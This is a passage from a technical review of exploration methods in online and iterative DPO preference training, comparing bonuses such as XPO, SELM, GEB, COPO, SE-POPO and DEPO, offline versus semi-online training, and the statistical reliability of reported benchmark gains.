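Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule and did not use an ensemble, so their result doesn't contradict SEA's. It agrees with SEA's finding that APL's advantage disappears in larger models. They suggest that the current model's own samples are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. In ActiveUltraFeedback, by contrast, the candidates came from 30 models of very different quality, and selection made a large difference. The model being trained may rarely have generated many of those responses itself, but it could learn from them because it was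 trained on other models' text in a single round of DPO.

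## What explicit exploration adds to plain iterative DPO

The XPO, SELM and VPO papers each compare a pipeline with and without their own exploration bonus to measure what it contributes. None reports a final lead over iterative DPO of much more than two points on AlpacaEval 2. Because their pipelines differ, these results can't show which bonus is best, or whether a lead would hold with a different starting model. In the GEB paper, Li and colleagues ran all of these methods in one pipeline.

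### A common rerun

The rerun used three iterations and two starting models, Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. In each iteration, the current model generated two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, labelled the pair. Only the loss differed between methods. For the main test, Li and colleagues generated 64 responses from each final model to every held-out prompt and computed the model's win rate against its starting model.

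With the KL penalty, plain DPO won 78.42% of these comparisons on Mistral, SELM 77.56%, VPO 78.57%, XPO 79.71%, and the three GEB variants 79.71% to 81.00%. On Llama-3, plain DPO won 73.11%, SELM 74.19%, VPO 71.61%, XPO 72.40%, and the GEB variants 74.34% to 74.98%.

The older bonus methods rank differently on the two models. XPO beats plain DPO on Mistral but loses to it on Llama-3, while SELM does the opposite. Averaged across both models, the three older bonus methods score 0.09 points below plain DPO. The ranking also depends on the metric. On Llama-3, XPO's model had a lower win rate than DPO's but a higher average reward (0.8119 versus 0.8050).

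GEB did better than plain DPO when Li and colleagues ran both experiments five times. Its average lead was 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and 1.0 to 1.7 points on Llama-3, and five of the six differences were significant at the 5% level. The six comparisons aren't independent, because the three GEB variants share the same DPO runs as their baseline, but they are the best evidence in these papers that a bonus can beat plain DPO. There were no such repeats for SELM, XPO or VPO.

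Part of GEB's lead over DPO comes from applying the bonus only to rejected responses. With this setup, the variant that penalises $\pi$ directly had the highest score on Mistral, 81.00%. Applying the bonus to all responses lowered its score to 79.78%, almost halving its lead over DPO.

Li and colleagues ran AlpacaEval 2 only for DPO and GEB. With Llama-3, plain DPO scored 25.72 and the GEB variants scored 28.27, 26.10 and 24.90. DPO solved 67.6% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, and the GEB variants solved between 68.4% and 71.0%.

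### COPO: estimating counts with coin flips

XPO, SELM and GEB use the language model's own probabilities to decide what training has left unexplored. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, keep a separate count of what the data already contain. Their method, COPO, chooses the policy that maximises

$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y) + \lambda}}\right]$$

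Here $N(x,y)$ is how many times response $y$ to prompt $x$ has appeared in the data, and the constant $\lambda$ keeps the fraction finite. The bonus is largest for a policy that generates responses with low counts.

A long response almost never appears twice, so COPO estimates counts with coin flips instead of counting responses directly. Each time a response appears, the program assigns it a random list of +1s and −1s, and a small network learns to predict the list from the language model's internal representation of the response. Since the lists are random, the network's best prediction is the average of all the lists for that response. After one appearance, every entry in the average is +1 or −1, so the mean squared entry is 1. After four appearances, the entries partly cancel, and the expected square is 1/4. After $N$ appearances, it is $1/N$, and its square root gives the bonus.

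Responses with similar representations share a count, so a slight rewording of a familiar answer should get only a small exploration bonus. How well this works depends on whether the representation distinguishes new ideas from new wording. Bai and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards, the total shortfall of the optimistic method behind COPO grows only as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ iterations, but the bound grows exponentially with the size of the reward weights.

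After three iterations on Zephyr, COPO had a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of 26.91, 4.72 points more than DPO and 2.66 more than SELM. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored 35.54, 2.37 more than DPO and 0.87 more than SELM. Without the length correction, COPO scored lower than SELM on Llama-3, with 32.94 to SELM's 34.78.

All 12 length-corrected scores that Bai and colleagues report for DPO and SELM match the SELM paper's to two decimal places, so they almost certainly come from that paper. If so, COPO's lead may partly reflect differences between the two groups' set-ups.

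COPO's lead over DPO also appears too early for exploration to explain it. As in SELM's loop, the bonus can't affect the responses labelled in the first iteration, but COPO was 5.90 points ahead on Zephyr after that iteration. The lead then shrank to 5.09 and 4.72. On Llama-3 it went from 2.79 to 0.39 to 2.37. The bonus may have improved the first update in some way other than getting labels for newly discovered responses.

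### SE-POPO: a bonus on the chance of winning

SE-POPO, which Mingyu Chen and colleagues describe in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, avoids the factor in XPO's guarantee that grows exponentially with the reward range. Its optimism concerns the chance of winning a comparison, where XPO's concerns the reward. With $\Delta$ again as the change in a response's log-probability from the reference policy, the bonus is

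$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{sam}}}\Big[\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y) - \Delta(y')]\big)\Big]$$

The opponent, $\pi_{\text{sam}}$, supplies one response in each labelled pair. It starts as the reference policy and stays fixed for $T$ rounds. The policy trained against it then becomes the next opponent, and training starts again.

Against an opponent whose responses have a reward of 5, a response with a reward of 5 wins 50% of the time and one with a reward of 6 wins 73% of the time. Labels therefore distinguish the two much more easily than they would with a weak opponent, which both would nearly always beat. The proof shows that as long as the opponent is much worse than the optimal policy, each cycle improves on it by at least a constant amount, so about $R_{\max}$ cycles are enough to produce an opponent strong enough for informative comparisons.

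When preferences depend linearly on $d$ features and $\beta$ is small enough, the number of labels grows as $d\,R_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a reward range of 5, $R_{\max}^7$ is about 78,000, while the exponential factor in XPO's guarantee is about 485 million. This comparison leaves out constant factors.

The version that Chen and colleagues tested is much simpler. Computing the bonus requires fresh responses throughout training, which they found too slow, so they replaced it with

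$$\alpha\, \sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta(y')\big)$$

This lowers the probability of the sampled response $y'$, as XPO's bonus does, but the effect weakens as the response becomes less likely. The experiment drew both responses in each pair from the current model and ran for three iterations, so it doesn't test the long cycles against a fixed opponent that the guarantee relies on.

Starting from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, SE-POPO scored 40.12 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.23 for XPO and 36.10 for DPO. On held-out prompts of the same type as the training prompts, judged by the annotator used in training, SE-POPO beat the starting model in 73.33% of comparisons, XPO in 73.01% and DPO in 72.37%. SE-POPO did best on four of nine academic tests, DPO on three and XPO on two.

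### Comparisons from 2026

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DEPO, which gives a larger exploration bonus when the difference between two responses' features points in a direction that earlier labelled pairs covered poorly. DEPO scored 41.56 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.14 for plain DPO.

The paper also gives results for XPO and SE-POPO, but it is safer not to count them as an independent replication. Its AlpacaEval scores for DPO, XPO and SE-POPO are 36.14, 38.23 and 40.13, all within 0.04 points of those that Chen and colleagues published. The reported spread of each score is 0.6 to 0.7 points, so new runs would very rarely agree this closely.

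The DEPO paper does measure directly how varied the labelled pairs were. By a standard measure of effective dimension, the pairs collected with plain DPO used 73% of the available feature directions, compared with 75% for XPO, 77% for SE-POPO and 81% for DEPO. The bonuses apparently broadened the data, though only slightly in most cases.

In DEPO's coding experiment, the labels came from running the programs on test cases. The starting model solved only 3.8% of the medium problems, where correct programs were initially rarest. Plain DPO raised this to 14.5%, XPO to 15.2% and DEPO to 18.8%. Plain DPO, which explores only passively, thus achieved about 70% of DEPO's improvement on these problems.

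*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces another method, DENPO. Nash methods drop the assumption that each response has a single score, and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Under two judges, DENPO's AlpacaEval scores were 2.12 and 4.64 points higher than those of INPO, an existing Nash method. These results don't show how much the exploration bonus adds, because DENPO also includes changes that stabilise large updates, and the paper compares it with XPO and INPO but not with plain iterative DPO.

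The table shows each method's final lead over plain iterative DPO, in percentage points. In the middle columns, the judge is the reward model that labelled the training pairs.

| Method | Comparison by | Mistral, training annotator | Llama-3-8B, training annotator | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELM | Li and colleagues | −0.86 | +1.08 | – |
| XPO | Li and colleagues | +1.29 | −0.71 | – |
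| VPO | Li and colleagues | +0.15 | −1.50 | – |
| GEB, penalty on $\pi$ | Li and colleagues | +2.58 | +1.23 | +2.55 |
| GEB, $1/\pi$ | Li and colleagues | +1.58 | +1.65 | +0.38 |
| GEB, arctanh | Li and colleagues | +1.29 | +1.87 | −0.82 |
| XPO | Chen and colleagues | – | +0.64 | +2.13 |
| SE-POPO | Chen and colleagues | – | +0.96 | +4.02 |
| DEPO | Zhang, Tang and colleagues | – | +1.6 | +5.42 |
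| COPO | Bai and colleagues | – | – | +4.72 (Zephyr), +2.37 (Llama-3) |

The rest of the pipeline can matter more than the bonus. Plain iterative DPO from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B scored 25.72 on AlpacaEval 2 in the rerun by Li and colleagues and 36.10 in the SE-POPO paper. The two groups used different reward models as annotators, and their setups may have differed in other ways. The gap of more than 10 points is about twice the largest lead in the table, so a method's score is meaningful only next to a baseline from the same pipeline.

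### Sampling error and random seeds

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. If each comparison is a simple win or loss, the standard error of a score near 28% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{805}} \approx 0.016$$

or about 1.6 points. For the difference between two independent scores, the standard error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.2 points. A difference would have to exceed roughly 4.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. GEB's best AlpacaEval lead, 2.55 points, is well short of this. The calculation is approximate because AlpacaEval also corrects for length.

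It is also too pessimistic, because both models answer the same prompts. A prompt that is difficult for one model is usually difficult for the other, so part of the error cancels. A paired test accounts for this by counting only the prompts on which one model wins and the other loses. GEB's lead of 2.55 points corresponds to about 21 more wins. If the results differ on 161 prompts, GEB wins 91 and DPO wins 70. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time. If they differ on only 81 prompts, the split is 51 to 30, and the probability is below 3%. The same two AlpacaEval scores could therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence, depending on how often the models' results differ.

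A paired test can establish that one finished model is better than another, but not that its training method is better, because running the same method again with a different random seed produces a different model. In the five repeats by Li and colleagues, plain DPO's win rate on Mistral had a standard deviation of 1.32 points. With that much variation, the difference between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. All three older bonuses were within 1.3 points of DPO on Mistral, so we can't tell from the rerun whether any of them helps or hurts.

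Seeds can matter much more when training is unstable. Oh and colleagues ran online DPO on harmlessness data with randomly selected pairs and three seeds per setting. With the same judge, the standard deviation of the win rate across seeds was 1.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 38.7 points for Llama-3.2-3B, so one run per method would have been nearly useless for comparing methods on the Llama model.

Repeated runs don't replace a large test set, though. If every run answers the same 805 prompts, the spread between runs doesn't include the error from the choice of prompts. A reliable comparison needs several seeds for each method and a paired analysis across prompts.

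### Tuning and the choice of a winner

A method with a bonus has at least one setting that plain DPO lacks, the weight of the bonus. Li and colleagues tried five weights for GEB and used the one that performed best. If the weight had no effect and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.32 points, the best of five runs would still score about 1.5 points above average. With three variants and five weights each, the best of the 15 runs would score about 2.3 points above average, close to the largest lead in the table for Mistral.

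The five repeats largely answer this objection for GEB, since its average lead on Mistral was no smaller than in the original runs. But the paper doesn't report whether SELM, XPO and VPO had a similar search, so its ranking of the bonuses is less reliable than its comparison with DPO. There were also no repeats of the AlpacaEval test, where GEB's best variant led DPO by 2.55 points and its three variants led by an average of 0.70.

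Chen and colleagues tried five weights for the bonuses in XPO and SE-POPO and chose the final ones by their performance on AlpacaEval. SE-POPO then showed its largest lead on that benchmark. Compared with plain DPO, SE-POPO increased the odds of winning by 5% on held-out prompts of the type used in training. The increase was 19% on AlpacaEval 2 and 16% when the training annotator judged responses to the same prompts. Either tuning on AlpacaEval or a real advantage on more varied prompts would produce this pattern.

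The weight on the bonus can determine whether DEPO beats plain DPO. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested four weights. In both tests that used the training annotator as judge, DEPO did worse than plain DPO with the smallest and largest weights. Only the two intermediate weights put DEPO ahead, and the paper's main results use the better of the two.

A fairer experiment would give plain DPO the same number of attempts, for example with different learning rates or values of $\beta$, and choose every method's settings on prompts outside the test set.

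### Sampling more responses instead of adding a bonus

A pipeline without an exploration bonus can still explore more by sampling more responses per prompt. A common procedure samples eight, scores them with a reward model, and trains on the best and the worst. A rare kind of response is almost four times as likely to appear in a set of eight as in a pair, and if the reward model scores it highest, it becomes the preferred response. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for the better of two.

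This is passive sampling followed by deliberate selection. A bonus that helps with two samples per prompt may therefore add little with eight. The rerun by Li and colleagues used two, so it doesn't show whether the bonus helps with eight. In the DENPO comparison, INPO drew eight responses per prompt from the current policy, while XPO drew eight from the current policy and eight from the reference policy. XPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from the starting model's 28.61 to 40.75, but there was no plain DPO run on the same samples, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the bonus.

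### Too few iterations for exploration to build up

These chat experiments all have three iterations, and a bonus can affect the labelled responses only from the second onwards. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, SE-POPO and XPO also had a bonus weight of zero in the third iteration, so only two updates used a bonus. Exploration that needs many rounds to find a rare response and build on it would hardly show up in such a short run. The small leads are therefore weak evidence against exploration in longer training.

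If the bonus were already leading the model to useful new responses, though, its lead should tend to grow as more of them are labeled. On held-out prompts of the training type, SE-POPO led by 0.14 points after the first iteration, 1.65 after the second and 0.96 after the third. The initial increase fits the exploration hypothesis. On AlpacaEval prompts with the same judge, SE-POPO already led by 1.87 points after the first iteration, then by 1.92 and 1.12. Some of the benefit on AlpacaEval, as with COPO, came before the bonus could affect which responses were labeled.

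### When the annotator is also the judge

In most of the comparisons above, as in the studies of label selection, the same reward model labels the training pairs and scores the final model. Exploration might make a method more likely to exploit the reward model's mistakes, because reward models are least reliable on unusual responses.

Chen and colleagues defend using the same judge for training and testing. They argue that in real use, the people who provide the preference labels would also be the ones the model has to satisfy, so changing the judge would be artificial. This is a good argument for measuring how efficiently a method learns its annotator's preferences. But the annotator in these experiments is a reward model standing in for people, and people may not share its mistakes.

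The ranking of the GEB variants can depend on the judge. By the training annotator's win rates on Llama-3, the arctanh variant comes first, $1/\pi$ second and the penalty on $\pi$ third. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, the order is reversed, and the arctanh variant scores below plain DPO. The differences are small enough for noise to explain the reversal.

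## How much online gain remains when exploration is limited

Researchers have restricted what an online learner can sample or when it sees the samples, and measured how much of its lead over offline training remains.

If online methods keep most of their lead when exploration is limited, new responses may not have mattered, or the restriction may have failed to keep them out. A model that trains repeatedly on its own samples can drift towards new kinds of responses even if each batch is slightly out of date. How to interpret the result therefore depends on whether the restriction removes new responses or only removes feedback on what the model currently writes.

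### Replaying an online run out of order

Tang and colleagues trained an offline learner on every response that an online run had generated. Both learners started from the same 770-million-parameter model and used the IPO loss, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between two log-ratios towards a fixed target. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model labelled the original offline pairs in place of human raters. The researchers then trained a smaller proxy model on those labels and used it to judge the online run's responses. An online run produced 128,000 labelled pairs, 32 at each of 4,000 steps.

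When the offline learner trained on these pairs in their original order, its training statistics differed from those of the online run by only about 0.1% for most of the run. Tang and colleagues then shuffled the pairs, so the dataset still had the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run, but in a different order.

Overall, offline training on the shuffled online data did only a little better than on the original offline data, and still fell far short of online training. The paper plots win rate against KL divergence but doesn't give a percentage for how much of the gap closed. The exception was a dataset from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chat models. On that dataset, the shuffled data brought offline training much closer to online training.

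The shuffled learner had everything the online run found, so access to new responses is not enough to explain the gap. An online learner also gets comparisons of its own current responses, which include its current mistakes. The shuffled learner trains on the pairs in a different order, so it develops different mistakes, which the saved data may not contain. It also trains on pairs from the end of the online run while it is still close to the starting model, and on some of the poor early pairs when it is nearly finished.

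These comparisons don't have to be perfectly up to date. Performance stayed about the same when the order was shuffled slightly, and fell only when the order became much more random.

Coverage was not sufficient in this experiment, but it may still have been necessary, because the successful online run had both new responses and feedback on them. Testing whether coverage was necessary would require an online run that labels the model's own responses but excludes new kinds of responses.

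The comparison with ordinary offline training also mixes differences in coverage with differences in label quality. The golden model labeled the original offline pairs, while the proxy labeled the shuffled pairs and became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data. Worse labels may have hidden some benefit from better coverage. The shuffled and online runs used identical labels, so comparing them avoids this problem.

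Coverage explained more of the gap in two variations of the experiment. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the preferred response in each pair, training on the shuffled data matched the online run's trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. With larger policies, of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training shrank on two of the three tasks they tested. The gap between ordinary offline and online training shrank more slowly. The main result may therefore depend partly on the use of small models and contrastive losses, which train on the difference between two responses.

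The failure might also have occurred because the shuffled data included many poor responses from early in the run. To check this, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly, even though the policy that wrote them had a very high win rate. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model. In standard theory, offline training should improve on the policy that wrote the data, but this assumes that the policy gives every response some probability and that the sample is large enough to include the unlikely ones. In practice, the final policy's responses covered little of what the starting model was likely to write.

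### Refreshing the sampling model less often

The graded shuffling suggests that slightly old samples are good enough. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this directly with semi-online DPO in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. In this method, a separate copy of the model writes the responses and is synced with the model in training every $s$ steps. Fully online DPO has $s = 1$. In offline DPO, the copy never changes, so the starting model writes all the responses.

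The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked each answer, and each training pair had one correct and one incorrect response. The scores are percentages of correct answers on three test sets, averaged over 50 samples per problem.

| Sampling copy refreshed | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
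| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Every step (online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |

Of the three tests, NuminaMath has the smallest standard errors, about half a point. On that test, refreshing every 100 steps kept 91% of online DPO's lead over offline DPO, and refreshing every 10 steps kept 94%. On the other two tests, the 100-step version scored slightly higher than fully online DPO, but the differences were smaller than the standard errors.

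The instruction-following experiments used 1,000 real user requests as prompts. A fixed reward model, Athene-RM-8B, chose the best and worst responses. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the final models on AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, and on Arena-Hard.

| Sampling copy refreshed | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
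| Starting model, no training | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Every step (online) | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |

Online DPO led offline DPO by an average of 21.8 points over the four columns. Refreshing every 10 steps kept 87% of that lead, and refreshing every 5 steps kept 90%. The one large shortfall is on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, where refreshing every 10 steps kept only 39%.

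These leads are much larger than any exploration bonus's lead over iterative DPO. The comparison is also cleaner than most, because the starting model wrote the offline responses and the same checker or reward model labelled both the offline and online ones.

However, semi-online DPO barely restricts exploration. A run of 1,500 steps that refreshes the sampling model every 10 steps draws from about 150 successive versions of the model. Suppose the model initially gives a good kind of response 1 time in 10,000, and each refresh multiplies the odds of that response by 10. After four refreshes, the model gives it about half the time. The experiment shows that online DPO doesn't need samples from the very latest model, but exploration could still be essential.

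Only offline DPO prevents the drift towards new responses, but it also removes feedback on the current model's mistakes. We can't tell from the tables which of these two losses hurts performance more. A test with only a few refreshes would help separate them, but Lanchantin and colleagues found that training on instruction following was too unstable with their settings even at 100 steps between refreshes.

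In the mathematics experiments, the online and semi-online runs also updated the reference policy during training, while the offline run kept it fixed. Updating the reference loosens the KL penalty, as in SELM's loop, so some of the gain may come from letting the policy move further from the starting model. This can't be the general explanation, though, because the gap was larger on instruction following, where every version kept the original reference policy.

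The model's sampling also narrowed while its mathematics scores improved. The entropy of its next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, fell sharply in all the online and semi-online runs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how this can reinforce itself, because a model that writes less varied responses also generates less varied training data for itself. Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding a reward for entropy but found it hard to keep the entropy stable. The gains therefore didn't depend on the model continuing to sample widely, although it may have found useful responses early in training.

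### Moving the reward peak

Another way to test the exploration hypothesis is to keep the training method fixed and vary how rare good responses are. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, starting with a toy problem. Each response was ten tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of 100, which allows $10^{20}$ responses, and its reward was its tokens' average score. The reference policy rarely wrote the highest-scoring tokens in one version of the problem, while in the other these tokens were close to its most likely choices.

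The learner generated several responses at a time and trained on the best one. Tajwar and colleagues fixed the total number of samples and compared small, frequent batches with large, infrequent ones, which require more updates on old samples. Small batches worked better in both versions, but large batches did much less harm when the best tokens were already likely.

They then trained language models on three tasks in which the reward depended only on the length of the response:

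| Task | Rewarded length | Such responses under the reference policy | Such responses in the preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode Length | Close to average | Common | Common |
| Min Length | As short as possible | Rare | Rare |
| Skew Length | As short as possible | Rare | Common |

For Skew Length, 95% of the responses in the preference data were cut to much shorter lengths. In all three tasks, a reward model was trained on the preference data and then scored the new samples.

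On Mode Length, collecting new samples more often made little difference, and on-policy DPO did about as well as offline DPO. On Min Length and Skew Length, collecting them more often led to faster improvement, and on-policy DPO reached shorter responses than offline DPO. The exploration hypothesis predicts this pattern.

Skew Length complicates this interpretation because its offline dataset was already full of short responses. Online training didn't have to discover these responses or the judge's preference for them, yet fresh samples helped even more than on Min Length, at least as measured by the reward model. So most of the gain on this task must come from something other than filling gaps in the data. Fresh samples may help the policy shift its probability a long way, with the reward model correcting it at each stage.

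Both kinds of problem also give some reward for responses that are only partway to the peak. In the toy problem, suppose the reference policy writes the best token at each of the ten positions with a probability of 0.1%. The best complete response then has a probability of 1 in $10^{30}$, but about 1% of samples contain at least one of the best tokens and earn some extra reward for it. In the length problem, a slightly shorter response is likewise slightly better. The experiments are therefore good evidence that online training helps when the peak is far away, but they don't test problems with no partial reward, such as Xie and colleagues' two-response problem.

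Tajwar and colleagues found the same benefit of fresh samples with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark that uses a reward model in place of human preferences. They could not control where the reward peaked, though they note that raters tend to prefer responses longer than most models write.

In Tajwar and colleagues' length tasks, learning was slower with four updates on each batch of samples than with one, while Lanchantin and colleagues saw no clear loss from semi-online DPO with 100 steps between refreshes. These results are hard to compare directly because the length experiments mostly measured how fast the reward improved, whereas the semi-online experiments compared the best models at the end of training. The methods also differ in how much they depend on fresh data. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which Tajwar and colleagues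 used in several experiments, assume that the current policy generated the samples, while DPO does not. Tolerance for old data also varied among the methods in their paper. PPO, which limits the influence of samples that no longer fit the policy, did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. Training on the best of several samples improved with a second pass but got worse with many more.

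### When the fixed dataset has better responses than the model

So far, the online learner has had access to better responses than the offline one. But when the model is weak and stronger models wrote the dataset, the dataset can have the better responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, trained five models with DPO on either their own responses or the responses in UltraFeedback, which come from many other models. They used PairRM to label both kinds of pairs and to compare each model's responses with those in the dataset.

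The table shows the change in the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score after one round of training.

| Starting model | Trained on UltraFeedback responses | Trained on own responses | Own response beats dataset response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.14 | +9.45 | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | +12.65 | +5.58 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +1.83 | −0.56 | 35% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | +0.16 | −1.60 | 23% |
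| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.79 | 22% |

Only Llama-3 did better when trained on its own responses, which were usually better than those in the dataset. The changes for the three weakest models are small enough that their direction may be due to chance, but the large differences for Llama-3 and Zephyr are less likely to be.

After a first round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr gained 12.51 points from a second round on its own responses, reaching a final score of 33.28, but only 3.00 points from a second round on more UltraFeedback data. When both rounds used its own responses, the second round added 5.46 points, for a final score of 19.16.

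This fits the view that new responses matter. The early Zephyr model rarely wrote very good responses, so ordinary online sampling produced little that was useful for training. The dataset supplied better responses, and after learning from them the model could generate useful samples itself. But in this case the new responses came first from the fixed dataset, not from online sampling.

Sun and colleagues added a control to separate the effect of response quality from the effect of which model wrote the responses. They trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better on average than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Zephyr gained only 5.41 points from them, about the same as from its own responses and far less than from UltraFeedback. They conclude that models need diverse data early in training and high-quality data later. But the two datasets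 probably also differ in the quality gap within each pair, and Melikidze and colleagues found that a large gap can by itself produce a good DPO model. UltraFeedback pairs often compare a strong model with a weak one, while two responses from the same Llama-3 model are likely to be closer in quality.

After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on the Llama-3 responses added 8.55 points, which is 58% of the way from the gain with more UltraFeedback data to the gain with Zephyr's own responses. Without the length correction, the Llama-3 responses did as well as Zephyr's own (37.03 and 36.85). So another model's better responses provided at least half of the apparent benefit of on-policy training at this stage. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also finds that frequent high-quality responses strengthen DPO's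 training signal.

This seems to contradict the replay experiments, where responses from a much better policy hardly helped. The distance between the data and the learner may explain the difference. Tang and colleagues' final policies had moved far from the small starting model, and both responses in each pair came from the same policy.

*InCo-DPO* (2025) describes a compromise in which a stronger model writes the first few tokens of a response, four by default, and the current model completes it. These short openings clearly raised the reward of the training responses while making them only slightly less typical of the current model. A few words can be enough to lead the model to a better response that it could finish but would seldom have started by itself.

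### More samples and different temperatures

If rare responses matter, sampling more responses per prompt should also help. Lanchantin and colleagues varied this number with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Accuracy on Math500 rose from 55.7% with groups of 4 to 58.1% with groups of 8, then fell slightly to 57.6% with groups of 12. Accuracy on NuminaMath followed the same pattern, at 37.7%, 38.8% and 38.4%.

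GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every answer is wrong. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of 4 samples has a 34% chance of including at least one correct answer, compared with 57% for 8 samples and 72% for 12. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is about 0.1% even with 12 samples. The lack of improvement beyond 8 samples therefore suggests that moderately hard problems had already provided most of the available benefit, but the experiment never reached the rare solutions that exploration is supposed to find.

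Much larger samples have the same limitation. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) studied how to choose DPO pairs from 200 responses per prompt, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and reached consistent conclusions with 400. Doubling the sample raises the chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 response from 2.0% to 3.9%. If rewards are normally distributed, the expected highest reward rises from 2.75 to 2.97 standard deviations above the mean. A change this small probably wouldn't affect the conclusions even if exploration mattered a great deal.

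Raising the temperature makes sampling more random by flattening the model's next-token probabilities. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) tested several temperatures over three iterations of DPO with Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model. Below about 0.9, training got worse because the preferred and rejected responses became too similar to tell apart, a practical version of the two-response problem. Above that threshold, lower temperatures gave better results, which the paper attributes to rejected responses that were harder to distinguish from the preferred ones.

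In *InCo-DPO*, raising the temperature hardly changed the average reward of the sampled responses, but it made them steadily less typical of the current policy. In the Gemma experiment, the lowest temperature that still produced distinct responses worked best. This suggests that even if the average hid a few excellent responses at higher temperatures, they were too rare to matter after three rounds of training.

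## Online gains with a fixed reward model and no new labels

Swamy and colleagues tested the exploration hypothesis by limiting the labels rather than what an online learner could sample. Their learner trained on new responses, but a reward model trained on the original preference pairs scored all of them, so the online and offline runs relied on the same human judgements.

### Why sampling should not help

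According to the information argument, such a run should have no advantage. Let $T$ stand for what people prefer, $D$ for the preference dataset, $\hat r$ for the reward model, and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that online training produces from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The reward model can learn about $T$ only from $D$, and the policy can learn about $T$ only from $\hat r$. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, then gives

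$$I(T;\hat\pi) \;\le\; I(T;\hat r) \;\le\; I(T;D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, beyond what the SFT model already contains. Suppose no pair in the dataset shows whether people like bullet points in a summary. The reward model's score for bullet points is then a guess, and scoring 10,000 new summaries with bullet points only repeats the guess 10,000 times.

Swamy and colleagues also prove a stronger result for reward models that can represent exactly the reward functions that DPO's possible policies imply, and no others. Training such a model on the pairs is the same problem as training the policy with DPO, so the policy that maximises the learned reward under the KL penalty is the one DPO would have found directly. This holds however poorly the pairs cover the possible responses, but it assumes exact optimisation and a policy class that contains the best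 policy.

The inequality limits information, not ability. Nothing scores higher than the dataset itself by this measure, even though a dataset can't write a summary. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that classical measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and argues that computation can create useful information for a learner with limited power. Sampling may therefore help a policy act on the facts about human taste already in the data, even though it can't uncover new ones.

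### The summarisation experiment

Swamy and colleagues tested this on TL;DR summaries with Pythia models. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and trained on the same pairs, and every run used the DPO loss with the same settings. In the online runs, the starting policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest became a training pair. GPT-4o compared each final model's summaries with human-written ones. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three seeds.

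| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one epoch | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
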